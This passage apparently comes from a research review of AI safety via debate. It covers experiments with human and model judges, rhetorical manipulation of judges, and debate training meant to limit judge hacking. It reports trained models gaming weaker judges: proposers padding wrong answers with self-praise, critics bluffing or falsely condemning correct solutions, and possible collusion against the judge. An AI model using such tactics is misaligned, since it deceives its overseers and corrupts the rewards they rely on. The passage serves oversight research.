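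The comparison is weaker because Michael and colleagues started the debates in February 2023 but the consultancies only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. It doesn't contradict the earlier null results, because nobody tested quotations without arguments. An opponent can help judges a lot when they face a possible liar, but still add little when they already have a good set of quotations.

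When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy (78 per cent for debate, 80 for consultancy). GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74 per cent if it argued for the right one.

### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, which many people have opinions about, unlike an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Before and after a session with GPT-4o, participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives accuracy in per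 cent.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for mainstream judges, who already agreed with the scientists, and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and that the smaller lead could be chance (*p* = 0.2). The leads differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, not because debate helped them more. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge still gave the right answer only 49 per cent of the time.

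GPT-4o also served as a judge. When it played the role of a participant, with that person's age, politics and views on COVID-19, its accuracy after debate was 78.5 per cent. Without a role, its accuracy was 69.8 per cent, about the same as that of the human judges.

### Ten topics from science

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested people on subjects most of them knew little about, such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and nuclear fusion. For each of ten topics, they wrote one true and one false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements. One general question was whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The matching specific question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, limiting an existing market, or instead paid for research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable.

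Judges first stated their general belief, then chose between the specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, they chose again. In one debate, a debater pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Neither debater had a hidden text to quote from, so their advantage was general knowledge and skill. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

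| Procedure | Judges | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | All | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| | True general belief | 47 people | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| | False general belief | 45 people | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Consultancy | All | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| | True general belief | 48 people | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| | False general belief | 32 people | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Debate, then simple vote | Groups of three | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 |
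| Debate, then weighted vote | Groups of three | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). It comes from 23 people who changed their answers, 19 of them from wrong to right. Part of the rise may be luck, because this group started unusually low compared with the average of 48.5 per cent before debate across all the human experiments. But luck doesn't explain most of it, because if those 23 people had been guessing again, only about 14 of the changes would have been in the right direction.

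The judges' final accuracy is less impressive than their improvement. With 92 people, 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It is about nine points above the result for consultancy, but the standard error of that difference is nearly eight points. People who started with the false general belief improved most but still ended below 50 per cent. Neither belief group's gain is statistically significant on its own.

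After consultancy, the judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73, while their accuracy fell by two and a half points. After debate, their confidence rose from 58 to 68.

One weakness is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no outside experts check them. Some of the statements are arguable. For example, one of the "true" general beliefs is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

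### Whether the correction carries over

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, the question might be whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They answered correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 57.6 per cent on the original questions. Carro and colleagues conclude from this that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions.

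The data don't establish that transfer occurs. The test of whether 58.4 per cent beats guessing gave a *p*-value of 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, and the value would be about 0.14 without it. The similarity between the two scores isn't good evidence of transfer either, because the difference between them could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Transfer may well occur, and a larger experiment could show it. For now, a developer shouldn't assume that someone corrected by a debate on one question will judge the next one better.

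### Voting and talking it over

The highest human score, 65.3 per cent, came from weighted voting, in which a more confident judge's vote counts for more. Carro and colleagues simulated the votes by taking individual verdicts from three of their experiments, putting people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and calculating how each group would have voted. Many of these verdicts also went into the 57.6 per cent score, so the result is not independent confirmation that debate works. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer for only two more groups out of 72 than a simple majority did. This mildly supports the theoretical case for juries.

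Discussion did not make the judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Model judges on the same questions

Several models also judged the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent (*p* = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent (*p* = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72 to 48 per cent, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 68 per cent of the time when the true side came first and 27 per cent when it came second.

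The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgments, with weaker AI models, which don't. This fairly describes the changes in accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate after its decline than the people were after their improvement. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little. This is consistent with the conditions under which debate helps model judges in other experiments.

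Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold the false general belief, so that they would have something to correct. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's result from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent and lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. They also told the models to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these figures may reflect how each model balances the two instructions more than how it weighs evidence.

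Discussion helped model judges when the panel was mixed. In panels of seven different judges, accuracy was 61.3 per cent before the debate, 58.3 per cent after it and 64.3 per cent after discussion. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Judges in the minority on those uniform panels gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. On mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. The mixed judges had different invented backgrounds as well as different underlying models, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

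### Four ways to sway a judge

In all these experiments, the debaters argued as well as they could but made no special effort to exploit the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debates in which one side did try to exploit the judge. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect before a judge who had not read the story. Neither model could invent facts.

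For each story they wrote one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulation, giving 68 in all. The four manipulations were:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts from that side's opening statement
- verbosity, which makes the same case at greater length with an extra reason
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon, which adds legal or forensic terms without adding evidence

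The culprit's accuser and the other side used each kind of rhetoric equally often, so the experiment could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

Judges sided with the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when that speaker used a manipulation and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. The reported shift of 8.6 points towards the side using the manipulation (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2, *p* = 0.002) is half of that gap. In ordinary debates, however, 71 per cent of judges sided with the first speaker. The manipulations therefore seem to have helped second speakers a great deal and first speakers not at all, although only 72 people judged an ordinary debate and this imbalance may be due to chance.

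No single manipulation had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, with about 75 judges for each, and are too close together to rank.

Liu and colleagues showed every manipulated debate to six models and kept it only if at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric already known to work on a model, which overstates the effect of an average long-winded or jargon-filled argument. But training a debater to win also selects the arguments that work, usually from many more attempts.

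Judges were also right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first, 63 per cent of the time against 41. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards the first speaker. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the four, so judges may have done better because those two stories were easier.

### Judges who looked for contradictions

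After giving their verdicts, 242 participants explained their reasoning in English. Nine of them pointed to an inconsistency in somebody's account, and all nine identified the culprit. Eight had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those sided with the manipulator, compared with 63 per cent of the other judges. This is consistent with cross-examination helping judges, but the sample is very small. All nine had also read the easiest story, in which 72 per cent of judges who gave reasons were right. Nine such judges picked at random would all be right about one time in twenty.

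The sample for reliance on physical evidence was larger, but the result was less clear. Judges who relied on it were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest. Most of the benefit came from a story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's heels had left marks in the carpet and the other side's best argument was that an innocent colonel had large pockets. In the easiest story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from rhetoric, since 69 per cent of those who did so in a manipulated debate sided with the manipulator.

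### How both 2026 results can be true

Carro and colleagues measured whether reading a debate brings people closer to the truth, while Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetoric sways people towards the debater who uses it. Both can happen in the same debate, since a judge may learn from the arguments and still give too much credit to the longer argument.

The tasks differ too. A fact that a reader may half remember, such as Concorde's years of service, can settle a question about aviation. The detective stories were written so that the evidence would fit more than one suspect. Even in the ordinary debates, judges named the culprit only 37 times out of 72, which is no better than guessing. So debaters who know more than the judge are not enough to ensure a correct verdict. The judges in the 2023 experiment, who did much better, could also ask questions and see verified quotations.

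A small average benefit can still be useful for training. If the honest side wins 57.6 per cent of debates, the reward slightly favours honesty, and random mistakes by the judges cancel out over many debates. After about 170 verdicts, this edge over 50 per cent is two standard errors above zero.

Debaters control their rhetoric, so its effect does not average out. Training reinforces whatever wins, and a debater can learn to exploit an 8.6-point advantage from padding an argument as easily as a 7.6-point advantage from being right. If only the dishonest side padded its arguments, and the two figures could be combined, the honest side's share would fall from 57.6 to 49 per cent and the reward would slightly favour lying. This calculation is only illustrative because the figures come from different tasks. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel and leave the honest side's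 advantage intact, but Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used a manipulation.

One possible precaution is to train only on verdicts that judges are sure about. Among people who read the science debates, accuracy was 61 per cent overall and 74 per cent for those whose confidence was at least 75. In the detective stories, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Before filtering verdicts by confidence, a developer would therefore have to check, on questions with known answers, that more confident judges are more often right.

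## Training models by debate before a weaker judge

A judge makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate when it only labels finished answers, but not when a developer uses its verdicts to train a model. In training, the model writes many solutions, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring solutions more likely. Suppose the judge catches most wrong solutions but tends to accept those written very confidently. The model may write few confident wrong solutions at first, but each one that scores well makes the next more likely. The judge is then wrong more and more often, even though it never changes. This is judge hacking, a form of what researchers call reward hacking.

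### Rewards from another model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a language model, mainly because human labels are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found the two methods about equally good for summaries and dialogue. It also introduced a direct form of RLAIF, in which the judging model's score is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a third option, verifiable rewards, which come from an external check such as an answer key. Developers therefore need a judge mainly for tasks that lack such a check.

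To study judge hacking, experimenters choose tasks with known answers but keep those answers out of the training. They can then measure the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0.

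The hypothetical examiner from the beginning, which accepts 70 of 80 true claims and 5 of 20 false ones, has an MCC of 0.58. Suppose a model learns to write for this examiner until the examiner accepts 76 of the true claims and 17 of the false ones. The model's reward, which is the share of claims accepted, rises from 75 to 93 per cent. The model is no more accurate, and the examiner's MCC has dropped to 0.16.

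### Trained debaters in 2024

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the small model Llama 3 8B to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first trained on verdicts from earlier experiments because the original version agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time. At each turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side, estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate after each speech, and trained the model to prefer the speech with the higher estimate.

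The judge became four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. Their success with the judge closely matched their success with a second judge, GPT-4o. The match was much weaker for the consultants, who had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

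Letting the debaters reply to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77 per cent of the time after a debate, 75 per cent after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 68 per cent after reading a single consultant. Debates with one turn per side worked as well as debates with two. Because the debaters could not choose their answers, the experiment shows how training affects a judge's verdicts but not whether it improves a model's own answers.

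### Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics

That was the main question for Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (Kenton also led the 2024 experiments with model judges.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not updated during training. The judge could solve 67 per cent of the held-out test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake the older one a company uses to supervise it.

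They compared three versions. In the first, the proposer writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. In the second, a critic argues against the solution before the vote. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the third, the proposer can also write a rebuttal. One model plays both proposer and critic, learns from both roles, and can reason privately before each turn.

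Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title as the paper that a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate.

The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on the held-out problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
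| True answers, no judge | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between using a judge alone and using the true answers. The two-point gain is probably real. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate was better, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures come from four debate runs, three solution-only runs and only one run that used the true answers.

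After the peak, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because Kenton and colleagues could identify each peak only by using the answers, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

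### A wrong answer that the judge accepted

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch.

Late in the solution-only training, the proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is the first one typed. Any selection of the first seven letters could still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, so the right answer is

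$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

After its mistake, the proposer remarked at length on how sound and easy to follow the solution was. The judge repeated the same reasoning and accepted it. Other wrong solutions in this version used an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts or declared the problem faulty. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of solutions contained commentary that imitated another participant. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

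With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts, but most of the other tricks did not develop. In one debate, the proposer calculated a minimum of about 15.86, below the true minimum of about 15.97, by using a value that the variables in the problem can't produce. The critic identified this mistake in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

### How much of the benefit came from the critic

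Part of the benefit may have come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. At any given step, the proposer had therefore had less opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses. Slower training alone would delay the decline but would not obviously raise the peak. Matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both roles had mostly stopped improving after about 40 per cent of training, with no clear sign of the cycles that theorists worry about. A solution-only run at the lower learning rate would help show whether slower training contributed to the benefit.

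Two simpler changes to the solution-only version failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to hack the judge even faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Accuracy started very low, but the reward gradually trained the proposer to ignore the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This is a mild test, since a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one following a prompt.

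### Limits on the critic

These results depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique, with a penalty for going over. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every exchange, apparently because long objections persuaded the judge more easily. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic always persuades the judge to reject the solution, right and wrong answers both get zero reward, so the proposer can't learn to favour right ones. The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its argument to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any objection. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

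A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, so the limit can get in its way. Nor did the limit make the critic honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the role to that of a defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the truth. In their view, it doesn't matter if the critic lies as long as the proposer's first answer improves. However, the same model plays both roles, so training also reinforces the critic's habits in the model that users would get. The experiment does not show whether those habits affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

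In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

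### An experiment in which the critic fooled the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was both proposer and critic, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. With this judge, debate training raised the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did, but less than training that used the true answers as the reward. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. A stronger judge also came to reject correct solutions, but more slowly. The results come from a single run of each version.

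The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, because the proposer has an incentive to be right as long as the judge accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 30 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they are still three times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones. If the critic improved until the judge rejected everything, that incentive would disappear, as seems to have happened in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits.

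Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results differ mainly because of the starting conditions. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used. If nearly every solution is right, a critic has few real mistakes to report, so it can earn a reward only by inventing some. In the Google DeepMind experiment, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so honest criticism could often succeed. Wells and colleagues also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens per turn, which may be too few for a critic to find the real mistake. Kenton and colleagues see this limit as an artificial way of making an easy task harder.

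All of these explanations are plausible, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which are correct. The word limit and the judge's strength have better support, because Kenton and colleagues varied each within their own experiment. Their critic dominated when it could write at length, and it bluffed more when the judge was weaker. The critic in the other experiment could write several hundred words to a weak judge, and it also spoke last.

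### When a rebuttal helps

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference in one-off judging. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals gave no advantage in training either, at least with their standard judge.

The result changed when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. The MCC then held up worst with no critic, better with a critique, and best with a critique and a rebuttal, and accuracy followed the same order. Training with a critique and a rebuttal under the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as training with only a critique under the standard judge.

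The transcripts suggest why. Under the weakened judge, the critic learned to bluff, for example by claiming the proposer had said things it hadn't, and the judge often believed the critic. A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to expose the bluff. The proposer's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading them.

The findings are therefore compatible. Elasky and colleagues had not trained their critics to win, and those critics rarely objected to correct answers, so there were few bluffs for a rebuttal to expose. A weak judge alone doesn't seem to be enough to make rebuttals useful, since they didn't help the weaker judges in that study. A judge may also be too weak to benefit from debate of any kind. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) concludes that debate beats consultancy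 only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. The weakened Flash Lite may still have been above that level.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training without changing any model. For each of 28 problems, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then calculated which solutions would win if each side submitted the best of several attempts. On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, so their value depends on the task as well as the judge.

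The two groups disagree about whether the critic has to learn. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from choosing the best critique over an ordinary one. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Their results may differ because Arcadia Alignment's method treats each problem separately, whereas in real training a proposer can discover a trick that works on a fixed critic and use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing a judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics, which would make such tricks spread quickly.

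### A failed trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used the 2025 protocol to train two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on questions about long stories. One copy played the prover, which splits claims into parts, and the other played the estimator, which rates the parts. Training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing useful.

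Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives are basically mismatched with what models can learn from this kind of training, and that small model size is not the only cause. Their experiment is too small to establish that. They updated the prover at most 20 times, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The theorem assumes an estimator that plays well, so the result shows how far a very small model falls short of that assumption but is little evidence about larger models.

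### Beyond problems with known answers

A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a critic can often point to the line where a solution goes wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when a task involves taste or values. A weakness in a research plan may take a page to explain, so limiting the critic to 150 words could do more harm there than in mathematics. Without a limit, though, the critic might win by writing more.

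Scoring only the final answer also makes the judge's work harder, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. A critic that finds a false step has therefore not shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge can decide the case by settling one small dispute.

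For tasks with no answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge but miss any mistake that the two judges share, which is a particular risk if they come from the same family. The judge and the trained model at Google DeepMind were closely related, and a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways.

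Debate training also depends on the two roles competing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect it to work on models that are not yet inclined to cooperate against the judge, but warn that already misaligned models could cooperate in this way.

The experiments also reward one solution to one problem. In a long task, the proposer might make an assumption in the second turn that causes trouble only in the twentieth, and a critic that sees one answer at a time would have no reason to object to it. Testing whether debate catches such errors would require a task of many turns, a critic that can question any of them, and a reward that depends on the final result.
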